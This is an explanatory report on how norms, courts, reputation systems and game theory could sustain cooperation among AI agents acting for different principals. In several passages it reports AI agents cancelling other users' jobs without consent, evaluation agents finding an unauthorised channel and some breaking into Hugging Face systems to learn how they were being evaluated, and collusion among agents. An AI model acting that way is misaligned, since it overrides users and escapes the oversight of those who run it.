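# Norms and Legal Institutions for Cooperation Among AI Agents

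## What institutions are and how norms differ from law

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps and acts on the world, usually on behalf of a person or firm, its principal. Agents that serve different principals have begun to trade, bargain and share resources with one another, and no single designer controls all their goals. People have long faced the same difficulty and have handled it mainly through norms and legal institutions. Norms are informal rules of behaviour that members of a group uphold themselves, by approving of some acts and punishing others. Legal institutions are recognised bodies, such as legislatures and courts, that make rules, judge cases or enforce judgments for a group. Either can make cooperation worthwhile for parties who would otherwise do better by cheating. Whether they could do so for AI agents depends on what each does.

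### Good agents and poor joint results

In December 2025 the AI company Anthropic let agents running its model Claude trade the belongings of 69 employees. Each employee said in a short interview what they wanted to sell and buy, and the agents then haggled in a chat channel without asking anyone for approval. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) reports that the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and that the employees met to hand over the goods. Anthropic added that policy and legal frameworks for models that transact on people's behalf do not yet exist.

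Voluntary sales are an easy case because a party who expects to lose can walk away. Sharing something scarce is harder. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) simulated groups of 4 to 16 researchers who each had an agent and shared one overnight budget of tokens, the units providers use to meter language model use. The budget was too small for everyone's jobs. Separate agents running Claude Opus 5 finished work worth 30% of the value of the best possible plan when they could message one another, and 7% when they could not. A single agent that served all the researchers reached 64%.

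Nothing in the set-up called for bad behaviour, and the models could handle each request on its own. Much of the trouble came from agents doing nothing. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol, 82% of the agents in groups of four acted at least once, compared with 25% in groups of sixteen. Some models' agents also cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without consent, though Opus 5's never did. Episodes with such interference usually scored higher, so a better total score can hide harm to individual users.

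A simpler experiment isolates one way in which individually sensible choices can produce a poor result for the group. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) gave nine agents one job each and a last chance to submit it. Server A could take six jobs and server B could take two. The agents had all seen the same accurate record showing that A, which had been down, was working again. In all 24 runs of one version with Claude Haiku 5.5, all nine agents chose A, so six jobs were completed and B went unused. Sending seven jobs to A and two to B would have completed eight.

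Game theorists call a set of choices an equilibrium if no party could gain by changing its own choice alone. Nine requests to A is not an equilibrium, because each agent had a 6 in 9 chance of success there and would have been certain to succeed by switching alone to B. The agents lacked only a way to spread out, so no threats were needed. When Ezaki and colleagues gave each agent a different number, without saying how to use it, two of the models spread their requests and finished more jobs.

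### When the poor result is the equilibrium

In a social dilemma, each party gains by defecting, but all do better if everyone cooperates than if everyone defects. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the standard example, the prisoner's dilemma, at the RAND Corporation in 1950. Suppose two agents agree to swap datasets. Each can send good data (cooperate) or junk (defect), and neither can check the other's data before sending its own. The entries below are the payoffs to the agent that picks the row.

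| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3 | 0 |
| **Defect** | 5 | 1 |

An agent that sends junk earns 5 instead of 3 if the other agent sends good data, and 1 instead of 0 if the other sends junk. Sending junk is better either way, so both agents defect and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each. This is the game's only equilibrium, and knowing more about the other agent does not change it.

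Changing the payoffs so that anyone who defects loses more than 2 points makes cooperating the better choice, whatever the other agent does. A penalty imposed on a party for what it did is called a sanction, and it can be anything from criticism or exclusion to a fine. If only half of all defections are detected, the sanction must exceed 4 points to have the same effect on an agent that decides by its average payoff.

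The public goods game extends the dilemma to a group. Players choose how much to pay into a pot, which the experimenter multiplies and shares equally. With four players, 20 tokens each and a multiplier of 1.6, every token paid in returns 0.4 to each player, so the payer loses 0.6 while the group as a whole gains. Each player ends with 32 tokens if all four pay in everything, and with 20 if nobody pays. If three pay in everything and one pays nothing, the free-rider ends with 44 and the others with 24.

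Experimenters often add a round of peer punishment, in which players can pay to punish one another. In the version that *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) uses to test language models, a player spends one token to take three from another player. This solves one dilemma but creates another, which economists call a second-order dilemma. Everybody benefits when free-riders start contributing, but only the punisher pays for the punishment, so each player would rather leave it to somebody else. Any scheme that relies on peers to enforce its rules has to overcome this problem.

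### Conventions, norms and formal institutions

The two servers and the dataset swap need different remedies, and a widely used classification starts from that difference. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) uses "institution" for any system of beliefs, norms or rules that shapes what participants do and the consequences of their actions. Where interests coincide, a convention is enough. A convention is a shared pattern that each party follows because the others do, such as driving on the left. Where interests partly conflict, the pattern needs rewards and sanctions from other members to sustain it, and it is then called a norm. A group can go further and create a formal institution by assigning roles, powers and resources so that the desired behaviour keeps recurring. Courts, auctions and voting systems are examples.

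Dafoe and colleagues also place institutions on three axes, from emergent to designed, from informal to formal, and from decentralised to centralised. The axes are "correlated, but not perfectly", so norms and law do not always sit at opposite ends of all three. In their example, users of a file-sharing network may start by refusing to share with people who share nothing. Programmers can later write that rule into the software, which then slows downloads for free-riders. The rule is now designed and formal, but in a peer-to-peer network it can still operate without a central authority.

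Medieval trade offers the reverse combination, rules that were emergent in origin and fairly formal in use. Masten and Prufer (2014) discuss the law merchant, which governed long-distance trade in Europe from roughly the 11th to the 14th century and which scholars commonly describe as privately administered custom that arose spontaneously. Computer scientists who build rule-governed agent systems have also found it hard to separate law from norms by origin. The opening chapter of *Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (edited by Andrighetto, Governatori and colleagues, 2013) notes the habit of treating social norms as bottom-up and law as top-down, but suggests that emergence plays some role in legal systems too. A rule's origin is therefore a poor test of whether it is law.

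### The three jobs of enforcement

A better test comes from splitting enforcement into three jobs: deciding what counts as a violation, detecting violations, and punishing them. Each job can belong to one body or be spread across the group.

| Case | Who decides what counts | Who detects | Who punishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gossip among traders | The traders, by shared custom | Whoever dealt with the cheat | Everyone who hears and stays away |
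| A trade association's boycott | The association | The association's auditors | The members, who refuse to deal |
| A court without police | The court | The injured party, who brings the case | The injured party and its allies |
| A state | Legislature and courts | Police and inspectors | Bailiffs and prisons |

Gossip is the purest norm of the four. It relies on community enforcement, in which strangers as well as the victim later treat a cheat worse. Its weak point is deciding what counts as cheating. If half the traders regard late delivery as cheating and half regard it as bad luck, the second group will keep dealing with the late supplier and the penalty shrinks. An association can fix this without any force of its own by publishing a rule and a list of offenders. Anything a group uses to determine which acts are punishable, from custom to a supreme court, is a classification institution.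 *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law* (Hadfield and Weingast, 2014) bases a theory of law on official classification paired with punishment by ordinary people.

Kerekes and Williamson's *Discovering Law* describes a real example of the court without police. Between 930 and 1262, the Icelandic Commonwealth had an elaborate legal system for settling disputes but no central government to enforce the results, so private parties enforced them. Modern states add specialists whom the group pays to punish. This takes the burden of punishing off individual members, although states still depend on victims to report most crimes. Across the four cases, a norm becomes law when a recognised body takes over the deciding, even though ordinary members may still do all the punishing.

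AI systems can also separate the jobs of making rules, detecting violations and punishing offenders. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026), the designers write the norms into every agent's instructions, the agents report one another, and the system removes offenders, who then earn nothing more. In principle, rule-making and punishment are centralized and detection is left to the agents. But the simplest version removes every agent that another agent reports, so in practice the accuser also decides the case. Because one agent's gain comes at the others' expense, an agent may benefit as much from a false report as from a true one. The paper also tests sturdier mechanisms.

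Central bodies can also give dispersed enforcers something they lack, such as a way to identify the agents they gossip about. *Cooperative Infrastructure*, a unit of the Cooperative AI Foundation's course for newcomers to the field, gives the example of identity documents for agents. A government could arrange for their issue, and other agents could then avoid any agent that has no document or has a bad record.

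### Making the forbidden act impossible

An agent that faces punishment can still break the rule and accept the penalty. A designer can sometimes remove that option by building the system so that nobody can perform the forbidden act, which computer scientists call regimentation. Noriega, Chopra and colleagues (2013), in *Regulated MAS*, credit Jones and Sergot with first drawing the distinction in this field and illustrate it with a bank. The bank's software can refuse any withdrawal that would overdraw the account. But it cannot stop the customer from writing a cheque for more than the account holds, so the bank can control that only through a rule with consequences for breaking it.

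When regimentation works, the group doesn't have to detect or punish violations. The experiments in *Worse Together* include a small example, a platform check that forces an agent to read its peers' messages before it commits. The check was among the measures that improved results, although it could guarantee only that the agent read the messages, not that it gave them any weight.

Regimentation can control only what happens within the system's own software. A marketplace can hold back a buyer's money until delivery, but it cannot make the seller ship. *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (2026) makes the same point about buildings, where a control system can block a command that breaks a rule on, say, room temperature, but the room may still overheat on a hot afternoon. Regimentation also requires designers to foresee what to forbid. *Institutional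 AI* (2026) therefore adds to regimentation and sanctions the task of revising the rules once the system as a whole has gone wrong.

### Whose agents are dealing with whom

Regimentation requires somebody who controls the environment, and whether anyone does depends largely on whose agents are in it. Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, contrast two cases. In a coding system with a planner, an executor and a reviewer, the agents have different roles but serve one goal, so the system is in effect a single actor. Its owner can rewrite the agents' instructions or replace all three with one agent. In a market, an agent that seeks profit pursues its own objective and may comply with the platform's aims, ignore them or undermine them. Norms and law matter most in the second case, because no principal can reprogram another's agents.

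Many real cases fall in between. The traders in Anthropic's market had different principals, but Anthropic supplied every model and ran the market, so it could have changed the rules at will. Agents that meet on the open internet may have no common operator.

Dealings between agents and humans differ again, because only the human has one body and one lasting identity. Törnberg (2026) points out in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* that AI agents can be copied, replaced or reconfigured, which makes reputation and sanctions less effective. He would therefore tie accountability to an identifiable person or organisation behind each agent. Thirteen years earlier, Noriega and colleagues took the similar position that when an agent merely represents someone, the rules bind the person represented, much as a business owner is responsible for a filing that an accountant prepared.

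### Cooperation and collusion

The payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 also fit two rival sellers, if "cooperate" means keeping the price high and "defect" means undercutting. Mutual cooperation again gives each seller 3, but this time the money comes from buyers, who are not in the table. This is collusion, which is cooperation among some parties at the expense of others they leave out. *Institutional AI* tests whether firms run by language models collude. The prisoners in the original dilemma also cooperate at others' expense, by keeping quiet about a crime. The Cooperative AI Foundation asks its students to imagine that both prisoners belong to a criminal community with a strong norm against confessing. The norm solves the prisoners' problem, but everyone else would be better off without it.

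The mechanisms that sustain honest trade can therefore also sustain a cartel. Dafoe and colleagues note that reputation systems in illegal online markets help criminals trust one another. They also note that productive societies deliberately forbid a good deal of cooperation, such as students sharing answers in an exam or firms agreeing on prices. A position paper, *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment*, accordingly sets the goal of sustaining beneficial forms of cooperation, not simply as much cooperation as possible.

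Having a common owner does not prevent this. In July 2026, about 1,200 agents in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity evaluations, which were meant to work in isolation, found an unauthorised channel and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. According to Törnberg, they shared discoveries, divided up tasks, developed their own conventions, and achieved things that isolated agents probably could not have. About 700 of them then took part in breaking into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to learn more about how OpenAI was evaluating them.

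## Game theory of cooperation without an authority

In the dataset swap, both agents send junk because doing so has no bad consequences for them. Game theorists have worked out what changes when the two expect to deal again, when other players hear how they behaved, or when each can read the other's program. In all these cases the players enforce cooperation themselves, without a court or a platform operator. The results are mostly theorems, so the open question is usually whether their assumptions hold for AI agents.

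### Two agents that keep meeting

Suppose the two agents swap datasets repeatedly, and after each swap they have a fixed chance δ of meeting again. Economists call δ the discount factor. Under a rule known as grim trigger, each agent sends good data until the other sends junk, then sends junk forever.

An agent that cheats today gains 2 points, because it gets 5 instead of 3. In every later swap it loses 2 points, because it gets 1 instead of 3. The expected number of later swaps is δ + δ² + δ³ + …, which equals δ/(1 − δ). Honesty therefore pays if

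2 ≤ 2 × δ/(1 − δ), or δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 1/2.

In words, the agents can cooperate if there is at least an even chance of another meeting after each swap.

*Cooperation in Large Societies* (Wolitzky, 2022) surveys the general theory. Under the theory's best-known result, the folk theorem, almost any outcome can be an equilibrium if players are patient enough, everyone sees every action, and each player gets more than it could guarantee itself alone. Such outcomes include permanent honesty and lopsided deals in which one agent cheats in every third swap and the other tolerates it. Sending junk forever also remains an equilibrium, so repeated dealing makes cooperation possible, but the players still have to settle on it.

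The ending also has to be uncertain. If both agents know that the tenth swap is the last, both will cheat in it. Nothing in the ninth can then affect the tenth, so they will cheat in the ninth as well, and so on back to the first. Agents hired for a fixed number of deals are in this position unless their principals expect to go on dealing. Frequent trading makes cooperation easier, because δ applies to the gap between meetings. Two agents that trade every minute have more future business to lose than two that trade once a year.

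### Strangers and the spread of distrust

Grudges between pairs stop working in larger populations, where the same two players rarely meet twice. Suppose N players pair up at random in each round. A cheat still gains 2 points, but it loses 2 only when it meets the same victim again. The required discount factor rises to (N − 1)/N, which is 0.917 for 12 players and 0.999 for 1,000.

A community can do better if players other than the victim also punish a cheat. *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (Kandori, 1992) showed that this can work even when players know only their own experience. Each player cooperates until somebody cheats it, and from then on cheats everyone. Deb and González-Díaz (2019) explain that players learn of the cheating through these defections. The victim cheats its next partner, who cheats the next, until defection reaches the player who started it.

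Duffy and Xie (2016), in *Group size and cooperation among strangers*, calculated how fast defection spreads among 12 players with a discount factor of 0.9. If later encounters are given less weight, a player who starts cheating and never stops meets a cooperator in about 30% of its encounters and another defector in about 70%. With the payoffs of the dataset swap, that player averages 0.295 × 5 + 0.705 × 1 = 2.18 points, less than the 3 points it would get by staying honest. Private grudges would not sustain cooperation in the same group, because they require a discount factor of at least 0.917.

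Contagion scales fairly well with population size. The number of defectors roughly doubles each round at first, so defection reaches most of a thousand players in about ten rounds and most of a million in about twenty. But for any given discount factor, punishment arrives too late to deter defection if the population is large enough.

One problem is that a player who has just been cheated might prefer to keep cooperating for a while, to slow the collapse of cooperation. Wolitzky describes how Glenn Ellison dealt with this in 1994 by making the punishment milder, for instance with a public random signal that occasionally restarts cooperation. The restart also lets a community recover from rare mistakes.

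Contagion, in which players who encounter a defection start defecting themselves, doesn't protect a large community from players who never cooperate. Sugaya and Wolitzky gave each player a small, independent chance of always defecting. In a large enough anonymous population, average payoffs then fall almost to the level of universal defection, however patient the other players are. The community has to tolerate the players who always defect, and one more is hard to detect, so a rational player can defect all the time and pass for one of them. Any open population of AI agents is likely to include some that are broken or malicious, so contagion is a poor way to govern it.

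Recognising one's partners is enough to sustain cooperation only if each pair meets often. A player learns one thing about one partner per round, so the rounds needed to check on everybody grow in proportion to the number of players. Gossip solves this because a player can pass on its opinion of everyone else in a single meeting.

Wolitzky sums up the trade-off between group size, patience and information in the ratio (1 − δ)N/K, where N players with discount factor δ are monitored imperfectly through a public signal that carries K bits per round. Incentives to cooperate vanish as this ratio becomes large. If the group doubles, keeping the ratio constant requires halving 1 − δ or doubling K. A market price or the level of pollution in a lake carries about the same amount of information however many players there are, while a system that rates each player separately carries more as the group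 grows.

### How much the others need to know

Gossip and ratings allow indirect reciprocity, in which an agent helps a stranger because third parties will later reward it. Nowak and Sigmund (1998), in *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring / The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity*, asked how much information this takes. In their model, a donor can pay a cost c to give a recipient a larger benefit b. Some players never help. Others, the discriminators, help unless they know that the recipient refused to help someone the last time it was asked. If q is the chance of knowing a partner's record, discriminators can hold out against defectors only if

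q > c/b.

Roughly, refusing saves c now and costs b later, but only if the next potential donor has heard about it.

Suppose one agent can answer another's query with 1 cent of computing (c), and the answer is worth 10 cents (b). Cooperation then requires the chance of knowing a partner's record (q) to exceed 10%. Agents must also interact for more than (bq + c)/(bq − c) rounds in a lifetime, on average. That is about 1.2 rounds if everyone knows every record, 3 if q is 20%, and 21 if q is 11%.

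Group size affects cooperation because information about each act reaches a smaller share of a larger group. In one set of simulations, about ten randomly chosen players observed each act. Cooperative strategies made up 90% of the population over time in groups of 20, 47% in groups of 50 and 18% in groups of 100.

Even with good information, cooperation in these simulations rose and fell. When nearly everyone helps, players who help indiscriminately do as well as discriminators and can become more common by chance. Once there are enough of them to exploit, defectors spread again. Nowak and Sigmund found that cooperation lasted much longer when they left out the indiscriminate helpers.

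### Who pays to punish

A discriminator who refuses to help a known cheat gets a bad score for refusing. Nowak and Sigmund (2005) point out in *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity* that punishing therefore harms the punisher, which brings back the second-order dilemma.

One solution is to excuse players who refuse to help someone with a bad reputation. *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* (2025) divides a social norm into an action rule for whom to help and an assessment rule for how an act changes a player's reputation. Only eight of the assessment rules that use both players' reputations produce stable cooperation, and all eight excuse these refusals.

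It is hard to tell which refusals were justified, because that depends on the reputation of the player who was refused, which depends on whom that player had refused, and so on. Occasional errors do little harm if everyone shares one list of reputations. But if players keep private lists, one misperception can make a fair refusal look like cheating, and cooperation can break down. Nowak and Sigmund suggest that gossip might help players agree on reputations, but players can also use it to spread false rumours.

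The political scientist Robert Axelrod explored another solution in simulations published in 1986. A norm against cheating tended to collapse when members could avoid the loss they took by punishing cheats. It survived when Axelrod added a metanorm, a norm of punishing those who let cheats off. In the public goods game, a punisher gives up one token to remove three from another member. Under a metanorm, a member who lets a cheat off therefore saves one token but loses three if even one other member punishes the lapse. The duty to punish can also apply to itself, so that members must punish anyone who ignores such a lapse. Once everyone expects everyone else to comply, nobody gains by being the first to stop.

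Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson concluded in 1992 that players can stabilise almost any behaviour, including behaviour that harms the group, if they punish both violators and those who fail to punish them. The only requirement is that being punished is worse for a player than complying. A population of agents could uphold a norm of honest delivery in this way, or a norm against telling their principals about mistakes. It therefore needs something other than peer punishment to ensure that its norms are good.

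### What a record has to contain

Ratings often record what a trader did but not what the other side did. Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2019), in *Simple Records Support Robust Indirect Reciprocity*, studied when such records are enough to support cooperation. In their model, a player's record counts how many times it has defected, and an occasional error adds one to the count. Two players cooperate if both their counts are below a threshold.

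This fails with the payoffs of the dataset swap. Cheating a cooperator gains 2 points, so a player will resist only if a clean record is worth at least 2. But defecting against a defector gains only 1 point (1 instead of 0), so a player who values a clean record that much will cooperate even with known cheats to protect it. Nobody then punishes the cheats, so a clean record is worth nothing. Clark and colleagues prove that records of this kind cannot robustly support cooperation in any prisoner's dilemma where cheating a cooperator gains at least as much as defecting against a defector.

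Simple records can sustain cooperation when the loss from being cheated is large enough. If a successful cheater gets 4 points instead of 5, and the victim loses 4 points instead of getting 0, players gain little by cheating a cooperator and lose a lot by trusting a cheater. With long-lived players and few errors, up to about 71% of the population can be cooperators.

Two changes can make cooperation possible in the harder case. The first is to add each partner's actions to the record, so that others can tell retaliation from cheating. Wolitzky reports that this addition restores a general folk theorem. The second is to let players decline a deal, for a payoff between those of mutual defection and mutual cooperation. A player who expects its partner to cooperate will not want to decline, so nobody needs to judge whether a refusal was justified. A marketplace for AI agents could offer both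 fairly easily, since it already handles the messages on both sides of each deal.

### Erased records and new names

In the models discussed so far, players cannot alter their records. *Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records* (Pei, 2024) studies players who can erase any entry about themselves but cannot invent one. The motivating example is restaurants that bribe customers to remove bad reviews.

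A player who can erase the latest entry in its record can always keep the record it has, so its prospects never get worse. It therefore cooperates only to improve its record, and there is a limit to how much a record can improve. Once a player reaches that limit, it has no further reason to cooperate. The longer players live, the more of them reach it, and Pei proves that sufficiently long-lived players almost always defect, however patient they are. This is the opposite of the usual result, in which a longer future makes cooperation easier to sustain.

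Some cooperation survives at intermediate lifespans if the payoffs resemble those of the dataset swap. Juniors, the players who have never cooperated, do so to become seniors, who then cheat everybody. This cooperation breaks down once there are too many seniors for the juniors to support. A software agent fits the pessimistic case if it has no natural lifespan and its operator can delete its bad reviews. If the operator could also fabricate good reviews, which Pei rules out, a good record would be even weaker evidence.

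A player can erase its record by taking a new name. Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick analysed such easily replaced pseudonyms in 2001. As Wolitzky explains, an established player who can start again under a new name can never be made worse off than a newcomer. Newcomers must therefore do worse than established players, or everyone would cheat and change names.

How much worse newcomers must be treated to deter cheating depends on how patient players are. Suppose newcomers earn 1 point per round during a probation period and 3 points per round afterwards. An established player who cheats and takes a new name gains 2 points at once, then loses 2 points in each round of probation. With a discount factor of 0.9, one round of probation is too short to deter this, because the loss is worth only 1.8 points today, but two rounds are enough because they raise the loss to 3.42 points.

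In Friedman and Resnick's scheme, newcomers, including honest ones, must first cooperate with established players who sometimes cheat them. If players also make occasional mistakes, this requirement limits how well the community can do, however patient the players are.

A waiting period is a weak form of dues for new AI agents, because an operator can register a hundred identities, let them all age at once, and then cheat with them one by one. Dues have to cost something for each identity, such as a deposit or a run of unfavourable trades. The alternative is to make identities expensive or permanent, for example through a law that ties every agent to an identifiable person or firm.

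### Copies and resets

Reputation deters a player from defecting only if that player will still be around later and cares what happens then. A running copy of an agent may end when its task does. If it cares only about that task, its discount factor is effectively zero and a bad record won't deter it. But its principal usually remains, so repeated interaction can still sustain cooperation if the record belongs to the principal and the agent acts in the principal's long-term interests.

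Copying an agent need not change the condition for cooperation. Wolitzky recounts a result by Douglas Bernheim and Michael Whinston about firms that compete in many markets at once. If the markets are identical and everyone sees everything, the condition for cooperation is the same as in one market. This is because the best way to cheat is to cheat in every market at once, which multiplies the gain and the later loss by the same number. A thousand copies that share one record, and that all expect to keep trading, would still need a discount factor of only 1/2 to cooperate.

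The result assumes that an operator will run as many copies tomorrow as today. Suppose an operator normally runs one copy, starts a thousand for a single round of cheating, and then goes back to one. It gains 2,000 points and loses 2 in each later round, so honesty is the better strategy only if δ is at least 0.999. A limit on how many deals one identity can have open at once would prevent this kind of cheating.

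Cooperation is similarly harder to sustain when news of cheating spreads slowly. If a cheat can exploit new partners for three rounds before others find out, the condition becomes δ³ ≥ 1/2, and the required discount factor δ rises from 0.5 to 0.79.

Resetting an agent's memory weakens its ability to enforce cooperation, because an agent that cannot remember who cheated it cannot carry out grim trigger. Partners who know this can cheat it safely. Keeping the records outside the agent solves the problem as long as the agent consults them. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, suggest that agents might also choose not to store some information because ignorance gives them a strategic advantage. They add that an agent's preferences may change during a game, either because the agent alters them or because humans reprogram it. Its past behavior under the old preferences is then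 poor evidence of what it will do next.

### Programs that read each other

Software also allows cooperation without future interaction, reputation or punishment. Moshe Tennenholtz introduced this idea in 2004 and called it program equilibrium. Each player submits a program to play on its behalf, and each program can read the other's source code before it acts. One such program cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own, and otherwise defects.

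If both players in the dataset swap submit this program, the texts match, so both programs cooperate and each player gets 3 points. If one player submits anything else, the other's program defects, and the player who switched gets at most 1 point. Neither player can gain by switching, so cooperation is an equilibrium even when the players meet only once. Hadfield and Koh note that humans have no comparable way to commit themselves.

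The matching rule is brittle because two programs that behave identically but differ by one comma will defect against each other. Computer scientists have since studied agents that predict each other's actions instead of comparing code. Language models are hard to predict because their behaviour depends on hundreds of billions of numerical parameters that nobody can read like ordinary code.

Exact matching is feasible for copies of one model with the same instructions, which could compare digital fingerprints of their files. Agents that serve different principals will usually have different instructions, so they would fail the test in the cases where cooperation is difficult. They could instead share a short program that handles only the decision to cooperate. Each side would then need proof that the program it was shown controls the other agent's actions. Tamper-resistant hardware could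 supply this proof, and Dafoe and colleagues list hardware among the possible commitment devices.

Two rival sellers could use the same short program to keep prices high. They would not need to interact more than once or threaten each other, so a regulator looking for a history of retaliation would find none.

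## Game theory of courts, contracts and specialised enforcers

Players who police themselves often fail because they don't know which strangers to avoid or can't tell a cheat from someone who was retaliating. A court can supply that information even if it can't punish anyone. Other models add a paid enforcer, a binding contract or a third party that acts for the players. Each of these additions helps, but it also requires the players to trust someone new.

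### A judge without police

*The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade* (Milgrom, North and Weingast, 1990) bases its model on the private judges who settled merchants' disputes in medieval Europe, particularly at the Champagne fairs. A merchant could sell poor goods and leave before the buyer noticed, and the judge could not seize property in a distant town. *What Lessons for Economic Development Can We Draw from the Champagne Fairs?* (Edwards and Ogilvie) argues that public institutions enforced contracts at the fairs, but the model's logic doesn't depend on the history.

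In the model, no two traders ever meet twice, and outsiders cannot see what happened in a trade. Without a judge, everybody cheats. With a judge, each round has six steps:

1. Each trader can pay the judge to find out whether its partner has an unpaid judgment.
2. The two partners trade, honestly or not.
3. A trader that paid for the check in step 1 can pay to bring a complaint.
4. The judge, who never makes mistakes in the basic model, awards damages to an honest trader whose partner cheated.
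5. The cheat pays the damages or refuses.
6. If the cheat refuses, the judge records this permanently.

Traders cheat any partner that has an unpaid judgment or that skipped the check. Milgrom and colleagues interpret this as refusing to trade.

The payoffs of the dataset swap show why each step is worth taking. Suppose an agent gives up 0.5 points to make a check and 1 point to file a complaint, and the discount factor δ is 0.9. The steps are easiest to analyse in reverse order.

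A trader with a clean record earns 2.5 points per round (3 minus 0.5 for the check), while a trader with an unpaid judgment earns 1. A clean record is worth 1.5 points in every later round, a discounted total of 13.5 points, so a trader who cheats will pay any award up to that amount. The victim expects to be paid, so they will complain if the award is at least 1 point. Cheating gains 2 points, so an award of at least 2 deters it.

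Traders benefit from checking a partner's record because a trader that skips the check cannot complain, and its partner, who can see this, will cheat it. They also benefit from avoiding anyone with an unpaid judgment, since a trader that already has one loses nothing more by ignoring a second and will certainly cheat. Punishing such a trader therefore requires no sacrifice, which removes the second-order dilemma.

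Any award J therefore works if

(2 − Q) × δ/(1 − δ) ≥ J ≥ the larger of 2 and C,

where Q is the cost of a check and C the cost of a complaint. In the example, J can be anything from 2 to 13.5 points. A larger award would fail, because the cheat would sooner give up its record than pay, and a victim who expects no money will not complain. Some award works as long as δ is at least 0.57, which is only slightly more than the 0.5 that two agents need if they keep meeting each other.

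The system can also work when costs are high. In one example from Milgrom and colleagues, cheating is seven times as profitable as trading honestly, a complaint costs three times the profit from an honest trade, and half of any payment is lost in transit. Traders still stay honest if δ is at least 0.9. They pay only for the checks, because the threat of complaints and damages is enough to deter cheating.

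The judge makes reputation easier to use but does not replace it. A trader asks the judge one question instead of tracking down all its partner's former partners. The judge's record also avoids the problem Clark and colleagues found with simple counts of past defections, because a trader gets a bad record only by refusing to compensate an honest partner it cheated.

### When the judge takes bribes

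The judge could threaten to report a false unpaid judgment unless an honest trader pays a bribe. Milgrom and colleagues show that traders can resist this if they expect a judge who has collected one bribe to keep demanding more. A trader that paid would then have no future profits to protect, so it would do best to cheat its current partner and ignore the judgment. In the example, that gains at most 3.5 points over sitting out the round. A trader that refuses sits out one round and then resumes earning the extra 1.5 points per round, which is worth 13.5 points. It therefore refuses, and the judge loses a fee and gains nothing. Refusing is worthwhile if δ is at least 0.7.

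Another kind of bribe, paid to hide an unpaid judgment, is harder to prevent. A trader could pay the judge to conceal the judgment, cheat a new partner, ignore the new judgment too and share the gains with the judge. The new partner would have no way of finding out. Milgrom and colleagues identify this problem but do not solve it. A marketplace for AI agents would face it if the operator could take payment to hide agents' unpaid judgments.

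A state with bailiffs can take the money directly, so traders need not check records before every deal. Milgrom and colleagues conclude that state enforcement mainly made policing trade cheaper, since private judges had already made it possible. They add that a full comparison would have to allow for state corruption as well.

### Agreeing on what counts as cheating

The traders in this model all agree on what cheating is. *What is Law?* (Hadfield and Weingast, 2012) drops that assumption. In its model, a seller deals with two buyers in every period and can sometimes save money at the expense of one of them. Buyers can punish the seller only by not buying for a period.

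Suppose the seller charges each buyer 10 points and spends 6 on doing the job properly, earning 4. With a discount factor of 0.9, a boycott by one buyer costs the seller 3.6 points, which is less than the 6 it can save by cheating. A boycott by both costs it 7.2, enough to deter it. The buyers therefore have to punish the same acts. But they may disagree about what counts as cheating, like the gossiping traders who were divided over late delivery, and neither can work out the other's standards. They need one public classification institution, such as a court, even if it has no power of its own.

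The buyer that was not cheated also needs a reason to join the boycott, because boycotting means giving up a period of profitable purchases. In the model, it joins because continuing to buy would show the seller and the other buyer that the public rules no longer serve its interests. They would then expect no more boycotts, and the seller would be free to cheat both buyers.

Joining is worthwhile if the rules agree with the buyer's own standards often enough. Suppose the goods are worth 15 points to a buyer if the seller performs properly and nothing if it cheats. If the seller would otherwise cheat this buyer in one period out of five, the rules have to cover only about 7% of the acts the buyer considers cheating. If the seller would cheat in only one period out of twenty, the figure rises to 63%. Both figures assume the buyer is sure the other buyer will join, and any doubt raises them.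 So buyers can have good reason to uphold a law they mostly disagree with, if sellers would cheat them often enough without it.

Hadfield and Weingast derive several qualities of good law, which philosophers usually defend on moral grounds, from what a buyer needs to know before it joins a boycott. The rules must be stable, because the buyer gives up trade now for protection later. They must be general, because no list can cover every future deal and the buyer must be able to predict rulings on cases that nobody else has foreseen. They must be clear and come from a single source, or one buyer may boycott alone. The source must be neutral, because rulings that depend on who is involved are hard to predict. Buyers also need a way to present their own evidence and arguments when a new kind of case comes up.

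Hadfield and Weingast added in 2014 that each buyer must predict the rulings correctly and also be confident that the other buyers predict the same rulings and expect it to predict them too. The system can therefore tolerate much less ambiguity than a buyer deciding alone could.

Custom can settle what counts as a violation while the members of a group see things alike. It begins to fail when they specialise, come from different backgrounds or invent new kinds of deal, because people then disagree in good faith. AI agents could reach that point quickly if they devise new transactions faster than customs can form.

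The theory has two limits. First, it shows that a legal order of this kind can last once it exists, but not how a group establishes one. Second, the rules need to serve only those whose help is needed to punish violators. If two wealthy buyers can deter the seller alone, the rules can ignore a poor third buyer. Similarly, a market in which AI agents do most of the buying could have stable rules that offer humans little protection.

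### Relationships and rules

Avinash Dixit's *Lawlessness and Economics* (2004) compares two ways of governing trade. Relation-based governance depends on personal ties and word of mouth. It costs little to set up, but each additional partner costs more to assess than the last because traders start with the people they know best. Rule-based governance depends on courts and public information, so it is expensive to set up, but each additional deal costs little.

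For instance, suppose a trader spends 1 cent assessing its first partner, 2 cents on the second, 3 on the third, and so on. A court system would cost it $50 to set up and 1 cent per partner to use. With 100 partners, relying on relationships would cost $50.50 and relying on court rules would cost $51. With 1,000 partners, the totals would be $5,005 and $60.

A group may keep relying on relationships long after rules have become more efficient. A court benefits everyone who trades, so each trader would like the others to pay for it. Traders with good connections may also lose their advantage once strangers can deal safely.

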